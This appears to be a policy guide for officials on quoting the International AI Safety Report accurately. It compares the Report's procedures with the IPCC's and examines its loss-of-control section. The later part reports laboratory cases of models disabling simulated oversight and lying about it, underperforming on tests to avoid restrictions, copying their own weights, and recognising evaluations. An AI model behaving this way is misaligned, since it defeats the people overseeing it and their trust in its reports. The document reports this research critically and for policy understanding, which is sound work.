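Bengio's position at LawZero raises a more ordinary conflict-of-interest question. He founded the non-profit in 2025 to build advanced AI that is safe by design, and The Korea Times reports that it has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. If policymakers come to fear the systems that companies sell today, LawZero's alternative looks more attractive. Both governments also have nominees on the Panel. None of this suggests that Bengio slanted any finding, and the 2026 edition lists LawZero beside his name. An official who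 cites the Report should still know about the connection, because an opponent may bring it up.

### Skeptics among the contributors

Some of the Report's contributors don't share Bengio's fears. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* lists the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both well-known critics of exaggerated claims about AI, among the contributors to the 2025 edition. Narayanan has been a senior adviser since the interim edition, and Kapoor helped write both full editions.

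The presence of prominent skeptics among the contributors helps an official whose opponent dismisses the Report as the work of doomsayers. It shows that they could read and challenge the drafts, and that they thought the project worth their time. Their participation doesn't establish that they agree with the section on loss of control, because the contributor list doesn't match writers to sections and the disclaimer covers them as it covers everyone else.

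Many contributors are on the other side. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both signed public warnings, are senior advisers. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the 2023 statement on extinction, was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition. Several writers work for organisations that specialise in the dangers of advanced AI, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. LeCun, the skeptic whom opponents are most likely to name, isn't listed as a contributor to any edition, although his former employer, Meta, reviewed both full editions.

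The 2024 rules called for experts "across a breadth of views", and the lists suggest that Bengio took this seriously, but he decided how much breadth was enough. Nobody has published a count of the contributors who think active loss of control is likely, so an official can say that the group included skeptics but not that it was a representative sample of the field.

### Companies and declared interests

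Bengio kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest. He recognised that this had a drawback, since companies were driving most advances in AI and doing some of the research on its risks. After publication, he invited them to submit evidence.

Fourteen companies reviewed the January 2025 edition and eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition. The 2026 list includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and, for the first time, OpenAI. It includes no Chinese companies, whereas the 2025 list included one, Zhipu.

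The British government's statement that there was "no industry or government influence" over the 2025 edition is therefore too strong. In the same paragraph, the government describes valuable input from industry leaders, which the writers included where needed. Bengio also thanked the company and civil society reviewers for making the text more comprehensive. An official should say that companies could comment but had no power over the wording. That is still a good answer to anyone who suspects that the Report is industry propaganda, or that it was written without input from the people who build the systems.

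Company research is harder to avoid, because much of what is known about the most advanced models comes from the firms that sell them. The 2024 rules also allowed some sources that had not been peer reviewed. In the interim edition, Bengio and his writers put an asterisk beside every reference published by an AI company, and beside preprints (papers released before peer review) when at least half the authors worked for one. They kept the asterisks in the First Key Update. Before quoting a striking result, an official can check in a few seconds whether the company that built the model also ran the test.

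The rules also required openness about contributors' interests. In practice, the Report has printed each person's employer and sometimes a change of job. For example, the interim edition notes that Pascale Fung advised on it before she joined Meta, and that Paul Christiano did so before he joined the US government's AI safety institute.

Scientific journals commonly ask authors to declare more than their employer, including their funding and consultancies. The contents list of the 2026 edition has no section for such declarations. The contributor pages also don't show who has signed which open letter, which a hostile committee member can find out in an afternoon. It is worth checking this first for the few contributors an official intends to name.

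## Weighing the Report against the IPCC

The IPCC asks its authors to disclose more than who employs them. It adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011 and a disclosure form that November, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). By then the organisation was 23 years old, and critics had found errors in its 2007 assessment. The Report is much younger, and nobody has yet put its procedures under similar pressure.

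An official defending the Report may be tempted to call it "the IPCC for AI", and the British government has encouraged the comparison. Its press release of 1 February 2024, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, described the guiding principles as "inspired by best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC". The four it named were comprehensiveness, objectivity, transparency and scientific assessment.

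Bengio's team on the International AI Safety Report works roughly as IPCC scientists do, reviewing existing research, reporting disagreements and recommending no policies. But the British government didn't copy the procedure that gives the IPCC its unusual authority, in which governments agree on a summary of the science line by line.

### How the IPCC produces a report

The rules of the IPCC (2013) divide the work into stages:

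1. Scoping. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers nominate experts for a meeting that drafts an outline. The member governments then decide whether to produce the report at all, and agree on its scope, schedule and budget.
2. Author selection. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The elected officers of each working group choose among them and can add other experts. They have to aim for a range of views and regions, normally with two or more authors from developing countries.
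3. Expert review. Outside specialists get at least six weeks to comment on the first draft.
4. Government and expert review. Governments and experts get at least eight weeks to comment on a revised draft, and each government sends one combined set of comments. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors have considered every substantive point.
5. Government assent. Delegates meet the authors and endorse the finished text.

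A full IPCC assessment involves 782 authors, 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* (2025).

An IPCC fact sheet describes three levels of assent that governments can give. "Approval" is the most demanding. Delegates discuss the summary for policymakers line by line until they all agree, and the authors check that every change is consistent with the underlying chapters. "Adoption" is agreement section by section, which the IPCC uses for the longer part of its synthesis reports. "Acceptance" applies to the full chapters. Governments confirm that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, but don't debate the sentences.

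Most of an IPCC report is therefore text that governments have accepted but not approved in detail, and the cover has to say so. The approved summaries run to a few dozen pages, and the volumes they summarize to more than a thousand pages each. An official who quotes an IPCC chapter is relying on wording that scientists chose, as is one who quotes the Report. But governments have at least accepted the IPCC chapter as balanced, which no government has done for the Report.

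Governments also have much less influence over the Report's early stages than over the IPCC's, since Bengio sets the scope and appoints the writers. The British comparison with the IPCC looks weakest on transparency. After finishing a report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. The Report appears to have no comparable public record, so an outsider can't find out what the Chinese or Saudi nominee asked Bengio to change, or what he answered.

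### What approval does to a text

Scientists who have attended approval sessions tell dramatic stories about them, but there is also some systematic evidence. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts of eight summaries from the assessments completed in 2007 and 2014 with the versions that governments approved. All eight grew, by 17% to 53%. In the 2014 assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

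For one summary, on the impacts of climate change, Mach and colleagues also sorted all 886 revisions by purpose. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the session, in response to written comments, mostly to make the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. The other 288, made during the session, more often added examples, adjusted the emphasis or made a finding more relevant to policy.

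On this evidence, governments mostly ask for more explanation. But two of the eight summaries, both from unusually tense sessions, lost a lot of text as well as gaining some. In one, a section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Mach and colleagues concluded that cuts on this scale may distort what a summary conveys.

The researchers classified the revisions to a summary they had helped produce, so they were partly judging their own work. Word counts also can't show whether a revision weakened a sentence, since a government can weaken a sentence by adding words.

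Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, is a better source on this point because she used interviews, observation and session records to study what delegates were trying to achieve. One tactic is delay. In Madrid in 1995, the Saudi delegation skipped a small group where other governments and the authors were working out acceptable wording, then objected when the text came back to the full meeting. It dropped its objection to one sentence only when Saudi Arabia faced being the only country named in a dissenting footnote.

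Governments also add qualifiers. During the 2022 approval of the summary on cutting emissions, Saudi Arabia tried seven times to insert "unabated" into sentences about reducing emissions. Fossil fuels are "unabated" when the carbon they release isn't captured, so the word would leave room to keep burning them with carbon capture. The summary grew from 31 pages to 53, and Hughes suspects some governments wanted to make it harder to communicate.

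She also found that around 100 governments send delegates, but only about 30 take an active part. In the three working-group sessions of the latest assessment, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions. "Agreed by 195 governments" accurately describes the IPCC's rules, but many of the 195 were absent or said very little.

Government approval can strengthen a text as well as weaken it. *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018) compares draft and approved sentences from the October 2018 session in South Korea. In the draft, international cooperation "can support" climate action in developing countries, but after more than seven hours of argument it became "a critical enabler". Delegates were also more careful than the scientists about one finding, and got them to lower its confidence level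 from high to medium because it rested on a single paper.

### How the income groups disappeared

One dispute shows how an uncontroversial fact can drop out of an approved summary. In April 2014, delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions. The draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups to show whose emissions were growing.

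The objections had started before the meeting. In a written comment collected by the IPCC, one government complained that grouping countries by income "can be misleading for policymakers" because countries move between groups as they get richer. Hughes attributes the comment to China.

This mattered so much because governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Under the older Kyoto Protocol, only developed countries had to meet targets for cutting emissions. A chart showing rapid emissions growth in the upper-middle-income group would have helped anyone who wanted countries like China to take on commitments too.

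The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that a smaller group argued about it for three days. The authors said that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. They also rejected the simpler division into developed and developing countries because it would hide how little the poorest countries emit. Opponents replied that income "does not capture history", meaning the emissions of countries that industrialised early. Some said "science has been manipulated for political purposes". On the last day, the authors offered to remove the word "income" from the section except in a footnote about methods, but several governments refused this too.

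On the Friday evening, the co-chair Ottmar Edenhofer told the full meeting that there was no agreement. The group met again and deleted every figure that used the income categories, along with one that grouped countries by region. It then failed to agree on replacement wording, so two paragraphs and part of a third were deleted too. Finally, China, India, Saudi Arabia and others objected to keeping the references to the relevant chapters, and these were also removed.

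The governments never showed that the figures were wrong. The material stayed in the full report, as the Center for American Progress pointed out, and some of the authors published the deleted figures in *Science*. An official could still cite the chapter, but would have to find it without the summary's help and couldn't say that governments had agreed to it.

Passages on loss of control would be vulnerable to the same treatment. A government whose companies lead the industry might want softer wording, and one trying to catch up might want a paragraph on the benefits of AI beside every risk. This is a guess, because governments have never tried to approve such a text.

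### Evidence and uncertainty

The IPCC also allows sources without peer review, so the Report's use of them distinguishes it from the IPCC less than a critic might think. IPCC authors have to give priority to peer-reviewed work, but they can also use reports from governments, industry and research institutions if they check the quality themselves. The IPCC's rules generally exclude newspapers and magazines, and prohibit blogs, social media and broadcasts.

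The Report's 2024 rules are shorter and looser than the IPCC's. They allow writers to use work that hasn't been peer reviewed, which the UK government justified by saying that the field is "developing at pace". Writers should cite "only high-quality sources" and acknowledge the limitations of the evidence where relevant. Bengio and his writers largely decide what counts as high quality.

AI companies and independent researchers often publish important results on their own websites, so a strict ban on blogs would exclude some of the best evidence on how the newest systems behave. Without such a ban, though, an official can't assume that a particular study is sound just because the rules allowed it. Pouget and colleagues also noted that the interim edition used only published sources and that its writers had no way to include classified or proprietary data, although companies keep much of the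 most current information to themselves.

The two also express uncertainty differently. The IPCC uses one fixed scale for confidence, from "very low" to "very high", and another for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The likelihood scale assigns each term a probability range, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The International AI Safety Report mostly describes uncertainty in ordinary words, for example by stating that experts disagree about a risk.

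Fixed scales make it harder for an official to exaggerate by accident, and they let readers compare findings. They also give governments precise wording to dispute. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the finding that human emissions had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, partly by deleting the word "very", but the approved summary kept it.

A likelihood scale like the IPCC's may not help much with active loss of control. Climate researchers can use physical models and a long record of measurements to estimate the probability of a given amount of warming. Nothing comparable exists for AI systems that undermine human control, so a percentage might look more scientific than it is. Still, when the International AI Safety Report says that experts disagree, an official can't tell from those words alone whether the field is evenly split or only a few people dissent.

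| | IPCC | The Report |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning body | Its member governments, meeting together | The British government, with the support of the governments at Bletchley Park |
| Number of governments | 195 members, of which 107 sent delegates to Berlin in 2014 | 29 countries and the EU nominated reviewers for the 2026 edition |
| Control of wording | Governments and authors agree on each line of the summary; authors control the chapters, which governments accept as a whole | Bengio and his writers |
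| Recording of dissent | Authors must record valid scientific views that don't fit the consensus; governments can have their disagreement noted | The 2024 rules let nominees have objections printed; it is unclear whether this still applies |
| Evidence admitted | Peer-reviewed work first, then government and industry reports that authors have checked; no blogs, social media or broadcasts | Any source the writers judge to be of high quality, including preprints and company publications |
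| Language for uncertainty | Fixed scales of confidence and likelihood | Mostly ordinary words |
| Time per edition | Five to nine years between full assessments | About a year, with shorter updates |

### What an official gains from government approval

An official who cites an approved IPCC sentence can tell a skeptical minister, "Our government agreed to this." A minister who dislikes the sentence then has to explain why the government has changed its position, even if a different party was in office at the time. Likewise, a Chinese or Saudi delegate can't easily dismiss the 2007 finding on human emissions as Western science, because both governments were present and accepted it.

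A sentence that governments have fought over can be more useful to cite once they approve it. In September 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage that linked warming to the total amount of carbon dioxide ever emitted. *Changing climate change* reports that it was among the last parts of that summary to be approved. The findings on cumulative emissions ended up 90% longer, by Mach and colleagues' count. Anyone who cites them can point out that governments with strong reasons to object had examined every word.

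Approval binds governments only politically, and some have tried to avoid that commitment. At the climate talks in Poland in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the IPCC report whose summary governments had approved two months earlier. The United States had already declined to endorse the report's findings at the approval session, and it has since withdrawn from international climate bodies. The approved text did not change, and officials in other countries could still quote it.

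The Report gives an official nothing like this authority, because a minister can reject its passage on loss of control without contradicting anything the government has agreed to. But no government has had the chance to delete a figure from the Report or add seven qualifiers to it.

If an official calls the Report "the IPCC for AI", a well-informed opponent can ask which governments approved it, and the answer is none. A longer but safer description is that the Report, like the IPCC, reviews existing research without recommending policies, but independent experts decide its wording.

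The Report's greatest advantage over the IPCC is speed. *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports* dates the IPCC's assessments to 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2013 to 2014, and 2023. If the governments at Bletchley Park had set up an assessment on the IPCC's usual cycle of five to seven years, the first edition would arrive between late 2028 and late 2030. Even the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming took almost three years from the invitation in the Paris Agreement to approval. Bengio's team published an interim edition, two full editions and two updates in less time than that.

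The IPCC's line-by-line approval session usually lasts about a week. Most of the time spent on a report goes into scoping, choosing authors, drafting and reviewing. Governments that wanted an agreed statement on loss of control could, in principle, approve a few pages based on an existing edition of the Report. They would need some weeks to read the draft and a week to argue about it, but the main obstacle is that they are unwilling to try.

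### Can one body do everything?

In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues gave three arguments that no single institution could produce an assessment that was fast, rigorous and politically accepted.

A report that covers only the risks of advanced AI can come out quickly, but many governments care more about sharing in the economic benefits and may ignore it. Covering everything slows the work and creates more to disagree about.

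The second difficulty is evidence, because peer review can't keep up with AI and companies hold much of the newest data. A strong, independent group of scientists should judge the sources, which vary widely in quality, and deal with firms that have their own interests.

The third reason is that policymakers are more likely to accept findings they helped to produce. But involving them takes time and can dilute the findings, especially on subjects like loss of control, where the writers have to judge how likely an uncertain future event is.

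Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would run a broad, slower process in which governments took part, as they do in the IPCC. A separate body would publish a yearly assessment of advanced AI, which independent scientists would control. They warned the UN against running a purely scientist-led process because it might weaken the content on risk without gaining the legitimacy that member states can provide.

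They also considered a middle option, IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity. Its member governments approve the summaries, but usually with less scrutiny of each line, and its authors draw on a wider range of sources, including nonprofit publications and indigenous knowledge. They say this flexibility has made its work less consistent and less relevant to policy. The approach might still be attractive for AI, because authors could use company reports and preprints, and governments would still have to endorse the result.

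Events since 2024 support part of the argument. The scientist-led report has continued roughly once a year, without any government agreeing to its text. Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition partly to complement the UN's new panel, the kind of division of work that Pouget and colleagues wanted. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, which resembles their suggestion that the two efforts share experts. If anything, Pouget and colleagues overestimated how current a yearly report could be. Bengio's team needed two extra updates in late 2025, and the 2026 edition still came out too early to cover that summer's escapes.

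Other parts of the plan haven't happened. The UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts in August 2025, but governments don't negotiate a summary there, so the proposed process for winning their acceptance doesn't exist. The yearly report also still has no permanent host outside Britain. Pouget and colleagues had compared three possible hosts on competence, independence, resistance to political disputes and global inclusiveness, and rated none of them strong on more than two.

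They also misjudged where political trouble would come from. They suggested, as an example, that Britain and the United States might object if a broader report diluted the discussion of risk, but the United States declined to back the second edition of a report that was almost entirely about risk. Keeping governments away from the wording protected the text, but the project still ran into political trouble.

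Nobody has tried to have one body manage all three, so none of this proves that it couldn't be done. The claim that it would be nearly impossible rests mostly on experience with climate change and biodiversity. It is a reasonable inference, and the dispute in Berlin makes it more plausible, but an official shouldn't present it as established.

Officials can cite the Bletchley declaration to show that governments take the subject seriously, even without an approved assessment, although the declaration is a diplomatic text with no evidence attached. They can cite the Report for what researchers know. The briefing should make clear which document supports which claim.

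## Quoting the Report accurately on loss of control

An official who wants to show what researchers know about loss of control will mostly need section 2.2.2 of the 2026 edition (pages 76 to 83), which Bengio and colleagues summarise in one paragraph of the executive summary. Busy people will read only that paragraph. They will learn that current systems can't cause loss of control but are improving in relevant ways. Only the full section says that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and that some think it could end in human extinction.

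### What counts as loss of control

The 2026 edition contains two versions of the definition. The executive summary and the glossary have the familiar wording, "no clear path to regaining control", but on page 76 regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Suppose an AI system had spread to so many computers that a government could remove it only by switching off the country's internet for a month. This would meet only the second version, because the path to regaining control would be clear but extremely costly. Few audiences will care about the difference, but an official should choose one version and keep to it.

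Mixing the Report's definition with a legal one is a more serious mistake. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets it beside the definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A company that could no longer reliably correct a model's behaviour, but could still switch it off, might have a problem under the code but not under the Report's definition. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report. An official writing about either set of rules should quote the rules themselves.

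The section on loss of control also covers less than its title suggests. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report described both passive and active loss of control, with a diagram, before concentrating on the active form. The 2026 edition moved the passive form to a footnote and the glossary. The judgement that current systems lack the necessary capabilities therefore applies only to active loss of control. Passive loss of control can happen even with simple software, for example if a welfare office stops supervising the software it uses.

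The section on human autonomy, which begins on page 89, better fits a case like the welfare office. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. But they call it "highly speculative" that such effects could add up and weaken whole institutions.

### The three conditions

Active loss of control would require three things at once, according to Bengio and colleagues:

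1. Sufficient capabilities. AI systems would have to be able to undermine human control. Roughly, they would need to hide their behaviour from the people overseeing them, carry out long plans in complicated settings, and resist attempts to regain control.
2. A harmful propensity. The systems would have to tend to use those capabilities in ways that lead to a loss of control.
3. An enabling deployment environment. People would have to put the systems somewhere that gave them the access and opportunity to cause harm.

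The International AI Safety Report lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, including persuasion, deception and self-replication. Experts don't agree on which combination would be enough to enable it, or how advanced those capabilities would have to be.

A system could acquire a harmful propensity in two ways. Someone could build or instruct it to undermine control, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less power over AI. The second way, misalignment, is the more common worry, and the 2026 edition contains two simple examples of how it arises. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In another, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.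 Neither system threatened anyone's control, and the experiments show only that a system can learn something other than what its developers meant to teach it.

The third condition depends on what the system is connected to and what it has permission to do. A system that can rent computing power, move money or run code in an energy grid has many more opportunities to cause lasting harm than a customer service chatbot. This condition is probably the most useful part of the section for an official deciding whether a particular system may work unsupervised, because a department can check a system's permissions without settling any scientific dispute.

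An official who cites one of the three conditions as if it were all three is misquoting the Report. For example, the claim "AI can now deceive its overseers, so we may lose control of it" rests on a capability alone and omits the other two conditions, propensity and environment.

### What models have done in laboratories

Most of the evidence on the first condition comes from experiments. Models have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Some have scored lower than usual on tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and the model copied them to a new server.

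Bengio and colleagues qualify these results, which sound alarming. Researchers had arranged the situations, and in one case told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs". When models behaved like this, they typically failed in basic ways or the researchers caught them. AI agents still lost track of long tasks and often couldn't cope with unexpected obstacles, although the length of task they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To cause loss of control, a system would have to combine several of these capabilities over long periods in the real world, which no system the writers had evidence about could do.

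An official can cite these experiments but must keep the words "laboratory" and "simulated". Without them, a committee will think that an AI system has already disabled safeguards at a real company.

The First Key Update of October 2025 covers the same subject briefly and more tentatively. Bengio and his team wrote that some models could, "under certain circumstances", detect that they were being tested and change their behaviour, making their behaviour after release harder to predict. This "potentially raises the risk" of someone losing control of them. The team cited only a few demonstrations, and research suggesting that models were not yet sophisticated enough at this to cause harm in real use. They also defined "control" but not "loss of control", so a reader can't be sure they meant the Report's narrow sense.

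Four months later, in the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests". This is one of the clearest cases of the Report's wording becoming firmer. An official should quote the later sentence and use the earlier update only to show how quickly the evidence changed.

### What changed between editions

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) contains the original wording, but Bengio and his writers have since revised most of it.

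| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents | Systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | The same in the summary; "extremely costly or impossible" to regain on page 76 | Narrower |
| Current systems | "No significant loss of control risk", by broad agreement among experts | They lack the capabilities, by "broad consensus" | They lack the capabilities but show "early signs" of them; no mention of consensus | Weaker reassurance |
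| Likelihood | Implausible, likely, or a "low-likelihood" risk that deserves attention | Implausible, likely, or a "modest-likelihood" risk that deserves attention | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention | Vaguer |
| Conditions | Several risk factors | Two: capabilities and their use | Three: the deployment environment is new | Fuller |
| Recent progress | Capabilities "currently limited" | "Modest advancement" | "More advanced planning and oversight-undermining capabilities" | Firmer |
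| Timing | No agreed method for predicting it | Unlikely within several years unless AI progress is extremely rapid | Uncertain | Vaguer |

In 2024 and 2025, an official could cite the Report as saying that experts broadly agreed that existing AI couldn't cause loss of control. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues made that judgement themselves, without attributing it to experts in general, and the change is easy to overlook. They may have thought that experts no longer agreed, or they may have just shortened the sentence. Either way, anyone who wants to cite a consensus has to cite an older edition and give its date.

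The January 2025 edition mentioned experts who think loss of control is likely as a separate group, and its executive summary specified that the disagreement concerned the next several years. The 2026 edition also merges this group into a larger one that considers such scenarios "sufficiently likely that they merit attention due to their high potential severity", which could describe both someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 90%. An official can therefore accurately cite the 2025 edition, but not the 2026 one, for the claim that some experts consider loss of control likely.

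It is better not to cite the change from "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" as evidence that the risk grew between May 2024 and January 2025. Both phrases describe what one group of experts thinks, and the Report doesn't explain the change.

The January 2025 edition contains the most specific sentence on timing in any edition. It says that if AI progress is extremely rapid, it is "impossible to rule out" that AI will develop the capabilities needed for loss of control within several years, and that if progress is slower, this is unlikely. People who quote this sentence tend to need only one half of it. After the writers had finished, Bengio added a note at the front about test results from o3, a new OpenAI model. He thought the results showed that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and he asked people to read the risk assessments with this in mind. An official who quotes the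 half about slower progress should mention the note.

The kind of evidence also changed. The two earlier editions discuss mathematical models in which capable AI systems with almost any goal have a reason to resist interference, since a system can't achieve its goal after someone has switched it off. They also note a weakness in this work: it often treats all possible goals, or all lessons a system might draw from its training, as equally likely. Developers have considerable influence over both. The 2026 edition leaves the mathematics out of the section and relies on experiments. Anyone citing the theoretical argument has to use an older edition and should include the objection.

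The writers also cut the list of relevant capabilities from ten to seven, dropping AI development, offensive hacking and general research. This doesn't mean they had stopped worrying about these, because they described the new list as non-exhaustive and mentioned both hacking and automated AI research elsewhere in the section.

The 2025 Report's conclusion lists "humanity losing control over general-purpose AI systems" among the worst possible outcomes, but the 2026 conclusion doesn't mention loss of control. If an official tells a minister that loss of control is one of the Report's headline findings, the minister may check the 2026 conclusion and question the claim.

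### What each edition says about extinction

No edition of the International AI Safety Report finds that AI will or probably will cause human extinction. The Report says that some experts take the possibility seriously, and the way it presents this has changed between editions.

The May 2024 version of the Report mentions extinction in its section on loss of control only by quoting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. It says that several hundred AI researchers signed the statement, "though without explicitly referring to loss of control". It also says that irreversibly losing control of some AI systems wouldn't necessarily be catastrophic, and compares this to computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet.

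The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 says that some experts "give credence to outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". It repeats the comparison with computer viruses and adds that researchers have described the path from loss of control to catastrophe "only in broad strokes". It also quotes the signed statement again, but this time says that loss of control was among the concerns that led people to sign it. The statement itself can't confirm the signatories' motives, so an official who wants to mention it should follow the 2024 wording.

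The 2026 edition keeps the sentence about experts who give credence to extinction. On page 77, Bengio and colleagues add that others think such outcomes implausible, because AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They left out the signed statement and the computer viruses. Their own judgement is only that the risk has "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

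"The International AI Safety Report warns of human extinction" is wrong for every edition. An official citing the 2026 edition can instead say, "Some experts cited in the Report consider extinction plausible, and others consider it implausible." This makes a weaker headline, but the official can defend it by citing page 77.

### What an official won't find

The Report gives no probability of loss of control because, according to the interim edition, researchers had no agreed method for estimating one. The 2026 edition's section on future capabilities includes two percentages, but they are for a different question: whether AI progress over the next few years could compress six years of advances into two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and skilled general forecasters gave it 8%.

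There is also no agreed threshold for making safeguards compulsory. Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to determine how likely a model must be to undermine control before such safeguards are justified. Even if experts agreed on a threshold, capabilities might interact in ways that made it hard to tell when a model had crossed it. A regulator therefore can't cite the Report to justify choosing a particular threshold.

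The Report also gives no date for loss of control. The 2026 edition includes four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to systems that match or surpass humans at cognitive tasks. These scenarios describe what AI might be able to do by then, and do not forecast whether or when people will lose control of it.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendation in its section on loss of control. The section ends with decisions that governments face, such as how to support better tests and whether to make rules about the access and permissions AI systems have. The Report says that restricting AI in critical settings could reduce its benefits, while allowing it widely could increase the risk if safeguards prove inadequate.

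The International AI Safety Report comes closest to giving advice on loss of control in its remark that managing it "could require substantial advance preparation". An official can quote that, but the quotation is accurate only if it keeps the word "could".

The 2026 edition isn't entirely neutral. In a different section, on models that anyone can download, it says that developers "should not release models without evaluating risks". An opponent might cite this to argue that the Report does make recommendations, but this one is addressed to companies and has no bearing on what a government should do about loss of control.

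### Repairing a line that says too much

If a draft briefing said "Thirty governments warn that AI may escape control," almost every part of that sentence would be wrong.

- "Thirty governments" is wrong twice, since 29 countries nominated reviewers to the Expert Advisory Panel and independent experts wrote the text.
- "Warn" turns an assessment into an alarm. The writers describe evidence and disagreement, and they state on page 44 that including a risk doesn't necessarily mean it is likely.
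- "AI" could mean the chatbot on the minister's phone. The writers judged that current systems couldn't cause loss of control.
- "May" hides the disagreement among experts. A listener could take it to mean a remote possibility or a serious chance.
- "Escape control" suggests a system breaking out of a locked environment, which isn't enough to meet the Report's definition.

An accurate version takes four sentences:

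> Independent experts wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, and nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN reviewed it. The Report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it, and that those capabilities were improving. Experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was, but it could be extremely severe.

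Each part has a page in the 2026 edition:

| Part of the line | Page |
|---|---|
| Independent experts wrote it | 9 |
| Nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN reviewed it | 2 for the list, 9 for their role |
| Early signs of the capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control | 76 |
| The capabilities were improving | 80 |
| Experts disagreed about likelihood | 76 and 77 |
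| It could be extremely severe | 77 |

The past tense is deliberate, because the evidence ends before December 2025.

Four sentences may be too many for a speech. A minister could instead say, "When independent experts reviewed the evidence for this year's International AI Safety Report, AI systems could not yet cause loss of control, but they were getting better at some of the things it would take." This version leaves out the governments, the likelihood and the severity, so there is less to get wrong, but it still gives the audience a reason to think about the subject now.

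### Repairing a line that says too little

A cautious official can also misquote the Report by understating the risk, and colleagues are less likely to notice. An example is "The International AI Safety Report confirms that loss of control is hypothetical and that AI cannot pose this risk."

"Confirms" is too strong. Bengio and colleagues wrote that there was not enough evidence to determine reliably whether and how today's capabilities would develop into a loss-of-control risk. They judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but didn't extend that judgement to future systems.

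Calling loss of control "hypothetical" has some basis, since Bengio and his team used that word in January 2025 and "hypothesised" in 2026. They meant that it hadn't happened. In a briefing, though, many people will take "hypothetical" to mean that the risk isn't worth their time.

"AI cannot pose this risk" leaves out the word "current", which turns a claim about today's AI into one that also covers future systems. It also omits how severe the harm could be, which is why some experts want governments to pay attention even if the likelihood is uncertain.

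A fair version, with its pages, might read:

> Based on evidence published before December 2025 (page 14), the International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control, although they showed early signs of relevant capabilities (page 76). It found too little evidence to tell whether these capabilities would develop into a loss-of-control risk (pages 82 and 83). It also said that managing the risk could require substantial advance preparation (page 76).

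The paragraph is still reassuring about the systems the Report assessed, and an official can use it to calm a nervous minister without misleading anyone.

### When an opponent quotes the same pages

Someone who wants to dismiss the risk can do so with little distortion of the Report, by quoting the first part of a sentence in the executive summary: "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". If the official's briefing said that thirty governments had warned about AI escaping control, this quotation badly undermines it. If the briefing used the accurate version, its second sentence already made the same point, and the official can reply that the Report's sentence continues "but they are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation".

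A better-prepared opponent will quote page 44, where Bengio and colleagues write that including a risk "does not necessarily imply a risk is likely, severe, or requires policy action". The quotation is fair, but it applies to every risk in the chapter, including fraud and cyberattacks, which have already hurt people. To learn what the Report says about loss of control in particular, the committee has to read the section on it, which calls the potential severity extreme.

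The opponent can also say that the evidence comes from artificial experiments in which the models usually failed or got caught. This is true, and the official should agree. But Bengio and colleagues also found that models had become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. A good test result is therefore less reassuring. The finding doesn't show that any model is hiding such a capability, and an official who implies that it does gives the opponent an easy reply.

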